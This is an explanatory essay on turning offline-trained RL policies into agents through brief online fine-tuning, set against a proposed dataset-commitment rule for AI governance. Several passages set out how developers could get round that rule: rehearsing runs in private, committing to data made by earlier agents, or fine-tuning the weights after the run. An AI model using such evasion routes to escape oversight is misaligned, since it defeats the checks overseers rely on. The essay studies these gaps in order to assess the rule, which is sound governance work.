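# Turning models trained on a committed dataset into agents by short online fine-tuning

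## Fixed datasets, interaction and the commitment rule

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer system to act. The system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to obtain more reward. Usually, the system learns while it acts. Offline RL trains it only on a fixed dataset of recorded experience. Offline-to-online RL starts with this offline training, then lets the system act and learn for a short further period, called the online phase.

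The difference between fixed records and fresh experience also matters to anyone who wants to check how an AI system was made. Before training starts, a developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its training data, called a dataset commitment, and later show that the data stayed the same. If the data were complete before the run began, the model did not learn during that run from the consequences of its own actions. Someone who thinks autonomous agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction) come from trial and reward could require such a commitment as a condition of training. The effect of this requirement depends a good deal on how easily developers can add an online phase after the committed run.

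### A robot hand and a pen

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen between its fingers. At every time step, the controller receives the state (where the joints and the pen are) and outputs an action (how to move the joints). It chooses the action using a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In practice, the policy is a neural network whose weights change in training. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A rollout is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded during one attempt.

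Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The average is over rollouts by that same policy, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a reward of 0 or 1, a hand that drops the pen immediately scores the same as one that almost gets it into position, so a policy that starts from random movements may go a very long time without any signal. Recorded successes help. Nair and colleagues had 25 successful but imperfect human demonstrations and added 500 attempts by a policy trained to copy the demonstrations.

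The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever produced the records. For the 25 demonstrations it was a person, and for the other 500 attempts it was the copying policy. A behaviour policy need not be skilled. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration and hand-written rules as possibilities, along with experts and previously trained agents.

The Q-function, or critic, estimates the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose that in some grip a push with the thumb leads to success 60% of the time, that the single reward of 1 arrives ten steps later, and that γ is 0.99. The push then has a Q-value of 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.54, although it brings no immediate reward. Training adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value at the next step. If no record shows a thumb push in that grip,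 the critic still outputs a value for it, which may be badly wrong.

### Who produced the data, and when

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sorts RL methods by who collected the data and at what point in training. The same criteria also apply to imitation learning, which is not RL.

In imitation, or behaviour cloning, the developer trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. The method ignores reward and assumes that an expert made the records, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Offline RL can start from the same data, but it uses the recorded rewards to favour some actions over others, so it can also learn from poor attempts. It can also combine parts of different attempts. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made an onion-and-meat soup and a carrot-and-cucumber soup, and could likely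 learn to make an onion-and-carrot soup without new practice.

Off-policy online RL lets the policy act during training. A growing replay buffer stores its attempts along with those of earlier versions, and each update can draw on the whole buffer. On-policy RL is stricter because each update uses only rollouts from the current policy, so the updated policy has to produce new ones.

| Kind of training | Who produced the data | When | Does reward steer the learning? | Can all the data exist before the run? |
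| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | An expert, human or machine | Before the run | No | Yes |
| Offline RL | Any behaviour policy | Before the run | Yes | Yes |
| Off-policy online RL | Current and earlier versions of the policy, often with older records | Largely during the run | Yes | No |
| On-policy RL | The current version of the policy | During the run, afresh for each update | Yes | No |

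A commitment made in advance therefore separates the top two rows from the bottom two, but not imitation from offline RL, which differ in how the training program uses the data. A rule meant to exclude all reinforcement learning would also have to cover the training code.

The terms are ambiguous, which would matter to anyone drafting such a rule. "Off-policy" methods can learn from data from any source but often keep collecting more, and "batch RL" sometimes means offline RL and sometimes a procedure that gathers a new batch in every round, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains. A rule that permitted "off-policy training" would therefore still allow interaction.

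In code, offline and online methods can differ very little. Levine and colleagues describe a general Q-learning loop in which every round first adds S new steps of experience to a store and then makes some number of updates. If the store already holds old records and S is zero, the loop is an offline method, though they warn that it is often not a good one. Setting S above zero again restores the interaction.

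Levine and colleagues partly answer how much a few fresh rollouts could add, using two bounds from earlier work on imitation. The bounds apply to a task of H steps and a policy that learned from perfect expert labels and errs with probability ε on states like those it learned from. If the policy learns only from fixed records, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy can act and an expert then labels the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps, and the second is one mistake.

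These are worst cases, and a cloned policy can do far better in practice, but the mechanism is real. After one slip, the hand holds the pen in a way that no demonstrator did, and the records don't show how to recover. Fresh rollouts do contain these situations.

### Committing to a dataset

In cryptography, a commitment is a short string that someone publishes now and can open later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines its two properties, hiding and binding, for a company that commits to a private model. Hiding means the string reveals nothing about the content, and binding means nobody can feasibly open the same string to different content. For training data, the procedure has four steps.

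1. Fingerprint the data. The developer runs every document through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. It then hashes those strings together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one string is left. The structure is a Merkle tree and the last string is its root. A change to any document changes that document's hash and every hash above it, including the root, so *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the root as a commitment to the whole dataset.
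2. Publish the root before the run, somewhere that nobody can quietly edit. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which protects a collection of sound recordings against tampering, suggests the version-control system git, the public logs that record website certificates, or a blockchain.
3. Train. In the *Poisoned Acoustics* design the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if there is a mismatch.
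4. Compare. An inspector with access to the data recomputes the root and holds it against the published one. Checking that a single document belongs to the set takes far less: its own hash and about log₂ n others, or 20 for a set of a million documents.

The comparison shows that a dataset is the one the developer fingerprinted. Verifying that the weights were also trained on that dataset alone is a separate, harder problem. Proof-of-training-data protocols, such as the one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), address it.

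Step 2 excludes interaction mainly through its timing, because the fingerprint of all the data has to be public before the first update. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead fingerprints each batch as the run consumes it, so that other people can check what went into a model and trust the reported results. That suits its purpose, reproducibility, but it doesn't exclude interaction, since a batch-by-batch record could be accurate even if the batches were the policy's own rollouts, produced minutes earlier.

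### What a dataset fixed in advance leaves out

The committed dataset cannot contain the trained policy's rollouts because its root was made public before the first update. The policy after a thousand updates depends on the data used in those updates, so its rollouts cannot exist until the updates are done. Adding them to the dataset later would change the root. The protocol of Choi and colleagues has the same limitation. It requires hashes of all the data at the outset, and they state that it does not apply to online or reinforcement learning because the data there is unknown in advance.

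In principle, a developer could evade this rule by carrying out the interactive run in private, saving every rollout, committing to the saved rollouts, and then repeating the same updates in the same order for the official run. The scheme of Choi and colleagues would make this harder because it derives both the starting weights and the order of the data from the hashes of the data. The private rehearsal would have to start from weights that depend on rollouts it had not yet produced. A fingerprint of the data alone offers no protection against rehearsal.

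The commitment rule also has a simpler gap, which takes no trickery to exploit. It allows the dataset to be full of agents' behaviour, provided that the agents existed before the dataset. Nair and colleagues count earlier RL runs among the ordinary sources of offline data. A model could therefore learn from a million rollouts by a capable agent without taking a step of its own during training.

Someone who wants tools rather than agents might value the exclusion for these reasons. A model that translates documents or predicts protein shapes is useful when someone queries it, and it doesn't need to pursue anything between queries. Training by trial and reward strengthens whatever works, including strategies that nobody wrote down or examined beforehand. Inspectors can search a fixed dataset before training starts, and the training process cannot collect more data.

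The technical literature partly supports this. Levine and colleagues place exploration outside the scope of an offline algorithm, so if the dataset doesn't show where the high rewards are, it may be impossible to discover them. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), following earlier work by Silver and colleagues, describes the intelligence that offline RL provides as "contained by the dataset".

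The reasoning holds for exploration but is weaker for agency. Levine and colleagues want offline RL to turn large datasets into "decision making engines". They say the method is meant to produce a policy that acts differently from the behavior in its records, and presumably better. Such a policy is meant to act as soon as it is put to use. Imitating an agent's rollouts can also produce a system that behaves much as the agent did. A commitment supports the narrower claim that the model did not learn from the results of its own actions during the run. That claim is valuable to the extent that such experience is hard to supply by other means or afterwards.

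The commitment rule is so far only a proposal in outline, and there appears to be no published regime that uses dataset commitments for this purpose. Existing law requires much less. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, and the EU AI Act requires a summary from providers of general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that no current policy requires a developer even to say whether a particular document was in the training data, and it leaves cryptographic approaches to future research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an open problem.

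The value of the commitment rule depends on how little interaction is enough to turn a model trained under it into an agent, and on whether the rule must continue after the training run ends. The rule blocks most of the route to agents if the conversion takes months of costly practice, but only delays the decisive step until after the run if it takes an afternoon. A root published before training covers only the data of that run, and anyone who holds the weights can go on training them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends the idea with a protocol that ties later training of a language model to a committed dataset, but such a design binds only the developers who adopt it.

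## How AWAC, Cal-QL and warm starts improve an offline policy online

Offline methods need little change in code to collect new experience, but Nair and colleagues found that several existing algorithms worked badly when allowed to do so, for two reasons. They tested the algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 15 recorded runs by an expert policy and 100 by a policy that copied the expert.

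Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method, trains a critic alongside a policy (the "actor"). SAC learned about as slowly with the old records as without them. When Nair and colleagues pretrained the actor by imitation, its performance fell as soon as the SAC updates began, and it then did about as well as a run from scratch. The problem comes from the γQ(s′, a′) term in the critic's target, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. If no record contains a′ in that state, this value is a guess. The actor is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, so it tends to choose actions whose values are guessed too high, and later updates copy the error into the values of earlier states. Offline training collects no new experience that could correct the error.

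Offline RL methods guard against these errors by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. BEAR, for example, trains an extra network to model the behaviour policy and penalises the actor for straying from that model. It did much better than SAC on fixed data but then improved very slowly online. The behaviour policy is easy to model while the data stay fixed, but online the network has to fit a shifting mixture of demonstrators and successive versions of the policy. Nair and colleagues measured the network's fit getting worse during fine-tuning. They think this made the constraint too strict, because it held the actor to an inaccurate model. Loosening the constraint brought back the initial drop they had seen with SAC.

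### Weighting the recorded actions

AWAC, short for advantage-weighted actor-critic, keeps the restraint and drops the extra network. Its central quantity is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in state s. A positive advantage means that an action beats the policy's average. AWAC looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage within a limit on how far it may move from the data:

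maximise E[A(s, a)] over actions a from π, subject to KL(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

Here π_β is the behaviour policy that generated all the records so far. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) over actions sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

To solve this, put a price λ on each unit of divergence, add a constant c that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero:

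A(s, a) − λ[log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) + 1] + c = 0

Rearranging gives the best policy within the limit:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)

The solution multiplies each recorded frequency by a factor that grows with the advantage. Suppose that in one grip of the pen, 20% of the records show a push with the thumb, with a Q-value of 0.54, and 80% show a curl of the fingers, with a Q-value of 0.29. If the current policy acts with the same frequencies, V is 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.34, and the advantages are +0.20 and −0.05. With λ = 0.1, the factors are e² ≈ 7.39 and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. Multiplying these by 20% and 80% and rescaling gives the thumb push 75% and the curl 25%, which raises the expected value from 0.34 to about 0.48. With λ = 1, the thumb push only rises to 24%, so a high λ keeps the policy close to imitation. An action that was never recorded gets a probability of zero, even if the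 critic wrongly gives it a Q-value of 0.9.

A neural network can't adopt these probabilities directly, so AWAC trains it to approximate them, by maximising

E[exp(A(s, a)/λ) · log π(a|s)]

over the recorded pairs of state and action. Without the exponential factor this is ordinary imitation. With it, each recorded thumb push in the example counts about twelve times as much as each recorded curl. The method only has to draw records from the store and weight them, and never has to estimate π_β.

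AWAC uses the same update offline and online. It first trains the critic and the actor for a set number of steps on a buffer that holds the fixed dataset, then alternates between updates and new rollouts, which go into the same buffer. The policy samples its actions, so some of them will be new. Each new action is stored like any other, and its weight goes up if it turns out well. The restraint on the policy therefore loosens by itself as experience accumulates.

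AWAC succeeded at the pen task from the previous section after 120,000 time steps of interaction, which would take a physical hand about 20 minutes. Nair and colleagues also had the simulated hand open a door and carry a ball to a target, with the same mix of prior data. AWAC learned both tasks, while most of the other methods made almost no progress in the same time. Demonstrations weren't always necessary. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushed an object across a table, the prior data came from 500 attempts by a random process. AWAC started at about the same level as its competitors but learned faster online.

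Three physical robots then learned from real interaction, with mechanisms that reset the scene before each attempt so that nobody had to stand by.

| Robot and task | Human demonstrations | Attempts by an imitation-trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-fingered claw turns a valve by 180 degrees | 10 | 200 |
| Robot arm opens a drawer with a hook | 10 | 500 |
| Four-fingered hand on an arm moves an object to the middle of a table | 19 | 50 |

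AWAC performed reasonably on all three tasks after offline training and improved steadily once the robots began to act. Plain imitation and two SAC variants, given the same prior data, improved slowly or not at all. Robot time is expensive, so Nair and colleagues compared fewer methods on the robots than in simulation. Most of the prior data came from a policy acting on the robot rather than from a person, and a dataset commitment would allow such data. For the drawer task, Nair and colleagues say that progress depends on an initial policy that succeeds at least sometimes.

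Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later method, trains its critic without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. It fits V(s) only to the Q-values of recorded actions, and the fit is lopsided. At a typical setting, an error counts nine times as much when the recorded action's Q-value is above V(s) as when it is below. If a state has two equally common recorded actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, an ordinary fit gives 0.5 and the lopsided fit gives 0.9. V(s) therefore comes close to the value of the best recorded action, and the critic can use r + γV(s′) as its target without needing the current policy's next action. IQL then trains the policy with the same kind of exponential weighting as AWAC.

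### Unlearning, and a floor under the critic

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared several offline methods on a task in which a robot arm uses camera images to pick up an object while a second object acts as a distraction. All of them reached about half of the maximum score from fixed data. AWAC and IQL then improved slowly online. The performance of conservative Q-learning (CQL) fell steeply at the start of the online phase, and it needed a large amount of interaction to recover before improving, eventually to a high level. Nakamoto and colleagues call the initial loss unlearning.

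CQL works on the critic instead of the actor. To the usual training error it adds a penalty, with a strength set by a factor α:

E[Q(s, a)] over the policy's actions − E[Q(s, a)] over the recorded actions

Minimising the CQL objective lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the dataset. Actions that the policy favours but the dataset lacks end up with low values, which makes CQL safe to train on fixed data. But nothing in the objective stops the learned values from falling far below the return of any real policy. This does little harm offline, because the actor depends only on which actions have higher values. Online, the critic starts to receive true returns, which are on a different scale from the values it has learned.

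In a given state, the offline policy might choose action A, which leads to success 60% of the time, so its true value is 0.6. Conservative training has left the critic's estimate for A at 0.1. Early in the online phase, the policy happens to try action B, which succeeds 30% of the time, and after some attempts the critic's estimate for B moves to about 0.3. The actor shifts to B because its estimate is now higher, and the success rate falls from 60% to 30%. It recovers only when further attempts at A have raised the critic's estimate for A past 0.3. In the experiment with the robot arm, CQL recovered during the same period in which its Q-values rose to the true range.

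Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, puts a floor under the critic. Nakamoto and colleagues define a critic for policy π as calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if, in every state in the dataset,

E[Q(s, a)] over the actions of π ≥ V^μ(s)

where V^μ(s) is the true value of following μ from state s. They use the behaviour policy as the reference, since its value is easy to estimate: add up the discounted rewards that actually followed state s in the records. To enforce the floor they change one term of CQL's penalty, replacing Q(s, a) for the policy's actions with

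max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))

In the one-state example, suppose the recorded attempts succeeded 40% of the time, so V^μ is 0.4. While the critic's value for A is above 0.4, the penalty pushes it down as before. Below 0.4, the maximum is 0.4, so lowering Q(s, a) further no longer reduces the penalty. The estimate for A should then settle between 0.4 and its true value of 0.6, and B, at 0.3, no longer looks better. This floor reliably protects A only against actions valued below 0.4. If A's estimate sat at 0.4, an action C with a true value of 0.5 could still overtake it, although C is worse. With neural networks, the floor is guaranteed only roughly and on average, not in every state.

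Nakamoto and colleagues tested the change on 11 tasks. In four AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In three kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to complete four jobs in one attempt. The other four are the pen, door and ball tasks with the five-fingered hand and the camera-based task above. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the online phase. Each group's row shows the average score across its tasks.

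| Tasks | AWAC | IQL | CQL | Cal-QL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntMaze (4) | 0 → 0 | 56 → 74 | 47 → 90 | 47 → 95 |
| Kitchen (3) | 1 → 11 | 48 → 53 | 47 → 53 | 42 → 76 |
| Five-fingered hand (3) | 41 → 38 | 45 → 75 | 28 → 57 | 39 → 96 |
| Camera-based picking (1) | 50 → 73 | 49 → 81 | 50 → 97 | 49 → 99 |
| Average of all 11 | 16 → 20 | 50 → 69 | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks and came within a point or two of the best on the other two. SAC without any prior data averaged 4 after the same number of online steps, so the fixed data mattered. The score before the online phase predicted the score after it poorly. IQL started highest of these four methods and finished third. On the ball task, Cal-QL went from 3 to 98, so an inspector who tested that policy at the end of a committed run, before the online phase, would have seen the hand fail almost every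 time.

Zeros on the four mazes pull down AWAC's average of 20, but without them it would still rise only from 25 to 31. AWAC fell from 29 to 13 on the door task and went from 6 to 8 on the ball task, although Nair and colleagues had reported that it learned both. Differences in implementation and in the number of online steps could explain this discrepancy, which is a reason not to put much weight on a single paper's figures for competing methods. AWAC's result on the pen task also looks less impressive in this table. It scored 88 before any interaction and 92 afterwards, so nearly all of its performance came from training on the fixed data.

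On the pen task, CQL unlearned badly, falling from 55 to 13 and staying there, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. How much the floor matters seems to depend on the composition of the data. Nakamoto and colleagues built a maze dataset in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. On these narrow data, CQL dropped at the beginning of the online phase and never recovered, while Cal-QL had no such drop. With varied data from the same maze, the two methods performed similarly because CQL's values were already above the floor. This agrees with the bound Nakamoto and colleagues prove on the total performance lost during fine-tuning, which favours Cal-QL most when the reference policy is nearly optimal.

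A small set of expert demonstrations is a narrow dataset that shows little of what can go wrong. It was a poor basis for further learning with CQL, but Cal-QL removed much of the difficulty with a one-line change to the training objective, using only the rewards already in the records. Nakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned only on the task that the offline data came from, so their results don't show how quickly a policy learns a different task.

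### Fine-tuning without the original data

During the online phase, Cal-QL still mixes old records into every update. This would be inconvenient for a developer with an enormous dataset, and impossible for someone who has the weights but not the data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested IQL, CQL and Cal-QL without the old records on one of the kitchen tasks. The success rates of IQL and CQL fell to near zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate fell and recovered, but then had difficulty rising above its offline level.

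Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, a drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from forgetting, damage so severe that recovery is nearly impossible. They traced the damage to the critic by keeping 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% old data in each batch. The less old data they kept, the more the critic lost what it had learned from the original dataset. Its values drifted further on that dataset's states and actions, while its errors on the new experience stayed small.

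Its values on the new data also went wrong at first, in what Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. When the policy starts to act, it soon reaches combinations of state and action that the dataset didn't contain, and a conservative critic gives these very low values. Suppose the true value of the next state and action is 0.6, but the critic estimates 0.05. With no reward at this step and γ = 0.99, the target for the current action is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, even if the action was good. The update moves the critic's estimate toward that low value, which in turn lowers the target for the previous action. If the conservative penalty stays on, it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions still further. By the time real successes have raised the values again, the actor has changed too much to recover its offline performance.

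Old records prevent this, but they also have a drawback. Zhou and colleagues compared Cal-QL with RLPD, which skips the offline phase and starts with untrained networks. RLPD draws half of every batch from the old records and half from new experience. It overtook Cal-QL in three environments, even though Cal-QL started with a pretrained policy. Continued conservative training on the old data helps early in the online phase but appears to limit the policy's improvement later.

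Their own method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), replaces the old data with a small amount of fresh experience from the old policy:

1. Load the policy and the critic from offline training. Most of the experiments used Cal-QL for this.
2. Freeze the policy and let it act for 5,000 steps. Store the results in an empty buffer.
3. Unfreeze it and start ordinary online RL, without any conservative penalty and without the original dataset. Zhou and colleagues used SAC with ten critics and four updates for every step of interaction.

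The 5,000 steps contain the states this policy reaches and the rewards it gets there. The critic can therefore adjust to the new conditions using reasonably good experience before the actor drifts far from this policy. In the experiments, the critic's values stayed steady and its errors on the original data remained small, although it was no longer trained on those data. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly.

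WSRL clearly beat the other methods that did not keep the old data, across seven tasks from the maze, kitchen and hand groups. It was also at least as fast as methods that kept all the old data. When Zhou and colleagues left out the warm-up, learning became slower or much more erratic. Filling the buffer with the same number of transitions from the original dataset worked less well than the warm-up, so the benefit comes from the policy's own recent behavior and not just from having something in the buffer.

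They also tried the method on one physical task, where a robot arm used two wrist cameras to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of online training, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robot-learning system built on RLPD, had the same prior data in its buffer and succeeded in none after 50 minutes. These results cover only one task with 20 test attempts. The prior data were also about as helpful as fixed data can be, since they were about 17,000 transitions saved from an earlier online RL run on the same task.

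WSRL matters for the commitment rule because it can continue training without the committed dataset. It needs only the weights of the policy and the critic, a way to act and a way to score the results, so keeping the data secret after the run would not prevent someone from turning the model into an agent. Withholding the critic might prevent this, if the critic is necessary. A developer could publish a policy without its critic, and a policy trained by imitation has no critic.

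### Whether the critic needs pretraining

Zhou and colleagues had already found that starting from the pretrained policy was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks. Starting from the pretrained critic clearly helped in the mazes but brought no additional benefit in some of the other tasks. They suspect that the maze critic is better because it was trained on data that cover many more situations. Two papers from 2026 go further and start from policies trained by imitation alone.

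Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, trained a policy by imitation on each of six simulated manipulation tasks, then compared online fine-tuning with a critic pretrained on the offline data against the same fine-tuning with a randomly initialized critic. The pretrained critic gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it made learning worse. In the cases where it sped up learning at first, the advantage faded. The results were similar with more updates per step of interaction and with RLPD as the online algorithm.

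Their explanation is that offline training gives the critic the wrong target. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. A critic fitted to the offline data estimates values under the imitation policy, but online training needs values under the much better policy it is heading towards. For example, a quick but awkward grip on a tool may be worth 0.2 if the imitation policy usually drops the tool from there, but 0.9 if the improved policy can nearly always correct the grip. The pretrained critic would steer the actor away from an action that it should learn to use.

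Dong, Polonsky and colleagues checked this on imitation policies that already succeeded almost every time. Even then, the offline critic ranked actions similarly, but not identically, to critics from fully trained RL policies. Three ways of pushing the critic towards higher-value behavior offline failed to close the gap. They also found that a single imitation policy chooses nearly the same action each time, so a critic trained on its rollouts gives almost the same value to everything. In AWAC, every advantage would then be close to zero and every weight close to one, so the weighted update would amount to imitation.

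More varied experience did help. They trained several policies on the same data, let each one act, and started the online phase with the pooled rollouts. This improved fine-tuning performance by 26% on average over a pretrained critic, and five extra policies worked best. But collecting these rollouts also requires interaction, in addition to the online phase itself.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with four other algorithms on eight groups of simulated tasks. They trained only the actor offline, by imitation, and added a new critic just before the online phase. In five groups the results matched or beat the usual recipe with a pretrained critic. The largest gain came in a puzzle where a robot arm presses buttons to switch lights, with one algorithm's final success rate rising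 from under 40% to about 70%. The other three groups, which use human demonstrations, showed no consistent gain. Li and colleagues attribute the usual recipe's weaker results to its critic's pessimism. Most recorded attempts in their harder datasets fail, so the critic learns low values and keeps them long after the policy has improved.

Before the policy acts online, Li and colleagues train the new critic for 10,000 steps on the offline data, including rewards, and use it to update the actor during those steps. They call this a warm-up, but unlike the warm-up in WSRL, it involves no interaction with the environment. It takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and skipping it could make the online phase unstable. The policy therefore enters the online phase after long imitation training and very brief offline RL, so calling the pretraining "critic-free" is a slight overstatement.

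Neither of the two papers includes a maze, so they contradict the maze results of Zhou and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Pretraining the critic probably helps when the data cover many different situations and the critic has learned real differences between actions. The case for it now looks weak for manipulation tasks that start from an imitation policy, but it would be premature to extend this conclusion to every kind of data.

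If the critic is dispensable, plain imitation on a fixed dataset may be all the preparation an online phase needs. The best evidence comes from physical robots. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They trained it further by imitation on each of eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg with a spatula and striking a pool ball into a pocket. The imitation-trained policies succeeded in 20.5 of 30 attempts on average. After an average of 19.1 minutes of online robot data, all eight policies succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts.

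A person took over the controls when the robot was going wrong and reset scenes between attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating these corrections. Dong, Hung and colleagues also tested a method that learned from human corrections but used no reward. It averaged only 22.1 of 30, and on the pool shot it did worse than the policy it started from, so most of the gain appears to have come from the reward.

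Even so, "imitation is enough" comes with conditions, one of which is that the old data is usually kept. In the experiments of Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, half of every training batch came from the offline data, rewards included, and EXPO-FT began with its demonstrations in the buffer. WSRL worked without old data, but its policy came from offline RL. None of these experiments combines an imitation policy, a new critic and no old data, which is what an outsider with only the published weights would start with. They could record new demonstrations, and the robot results suggest that a small number may be enough. The alternative is on-policy RL, which doesn't reuse old data, but on-policy methods were about ten times slower than off-policy ones in the HalfCheetah tests of Nair and colleagues.

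The starting policy also has to succeed some of the time. Dong, Hung and colleagues collected demonstrations and continued imitation until a policy succeeded roughly 40% of the time before starting online training. That threshold is probably a practical choice rather than a hard limit, since Cal-QL went from 3 to 98 on the ball task, with successful demonstrations still in its data. But if the policy never succeeds and the data contains no successes, the online phase has no reward to learn from.

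*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) raises the most principled objection. It proves that standard imitation sometimes produces a policy that no amount of practice will improve if the policy itself chooses the actions. If the dataset happens to omit one of the demonstrator's actions, the standard method gives that action zero probability. The policy then never tries the action, so practice can't reveal whether it is the best one. Suppose a demonstrator uses the best action in a certain state 2% of the time, and the dataset records 50 visits to that state. The chance that the action is missing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

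Mixing in some random actions only partly fixes this. To keep the imitation as accurate as it was, the amount of randomness has to shrink as the dataset grows, so the policy would try the missing action very rarely. However, the proof covers the worst case for a policy with separate probabilities for each state. A neural network generalises between similar states, and a robot's movements vary continuously, so a slightly different push may be close enough to the missing one. The method in both papers led by Dong uses this by taking several actions proposed by the imitation policy, adding a small adjustment to each, and executing whichever the critic rates highest. This can refine a movement the policy already makes, but it is much less likely to find one unlike anything in the demonstrations.

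So the inference holds in a limited form. Imitation on fixed data can be a sufficient start for a short online phase if the resulting policy sometimes succeeds and doesn't leave out the actions that matter. Whoever runs the online phase must also be able to supply rewards and, for most of the methods tested so far, some records. A stricter commitment rule that allowed imitation during the committed run but banned offline RL would probably add little delay, because the policies that reached 30 out of 30 on real robots had learned by imitation until the online phase began.

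## How much interaction is enough in simulation and robotics

The eight robot policies in the previous section that succeeded 30 times out of 30 used an average of 19.1 minutes of online data. Minutes of data are one of several units used in papers to measure how much an online phase requires.

### Steps, hours and human labour

The most common unit of interaction is the environment step, which is one action by the policy. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Robot time is the number of steps divided by the control rate, which varies a lot. AWAC's 120,000 steps on the pen task correspond to 20 minutes because the simulated hand acts 100 times per second. The robots in EXPO-FT act 10 times per second, so 120,000 steps would take them 3 hours and 20 minutes.

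A developer can save robot time by using more computation to make extra gradient updates, the small changes that training makes to a network's weights. When Nakamoto and colleagues raised the number of updates in Cal-QL from one to 20 for every environment step, it learned more from the same amount of interaction. They first had to change the critic's design, because so many updates on so little new experience made the critic overfit.

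EXPO-FT did not need much computing power. Dong, Hung and colleagues ran their experiments on two H200 GPUs, although they fine-tuned a type of model that usually has billions of parameters.

The human labour is harder to quantify. For each task, Dong, Hung and colleagues set up the cameras, recorded demonstrations if the initial policy was too weak, and wrote a rule for detecting success automatically. In the task of moving candies with a spoon, the program looks for candy-coloured pixels once the spoon is above a certain height, then checks whether the number of candies decreases over the target container. An operator also had to be present to make corrections, which were frequent at first and eventually stopped.

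The 19.1 minutes seem to cover only the time in which the robot was acting, since the reported times roughly match the reported 8,000 to 20,000 steps at 10 steps per second. If each attempt lasted 10 seconds, 19.1 minutes would be about 115 attempts. A 15-second reset after each one would add almost 29 minutes, and pauses for computation would add more, so an afternoon per task is probably a more accurate description than 20 minutes.

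A simulator can be reset at will, usually has a built-in reward, and can run in many copies at once. Each step requires little besides computation, which is also true of many tasks for language models.

### The wait for the first success

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no successful records, a policy has nothing to learn from until it succeeds once. If each episode succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that K episodes all fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

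1 − (1 − p)^K

The table applies this to three starting policies, assuming that an episode takes 30 seconds including the reset.

| Success rate p | Chance of a success within 100 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance | Robot time for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | about 3 million | 2.8 years |
| 0.01 | 63% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.4 | nearly 100% | 6 | 3 minutes |

Pretraining that raises p from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the wait 10,000 times shorter. The last row shows the success rate at which Dong, Hung and colleagues were willing to start online training.

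A moderate improvement at each movement can produce a gain this large. If a task has 20 stages that must all go right, a policy that gets through each stage half the time has a 0.5²⁰ chance of completing the task, or about one in a million. At 80% per stage, the chance is 0.8²⁰, a little over one in a hundred. A test of 20 complete attempts would most likely show 20 failures for either policy, even though the better policy is hours away from its first success and the other is years away.

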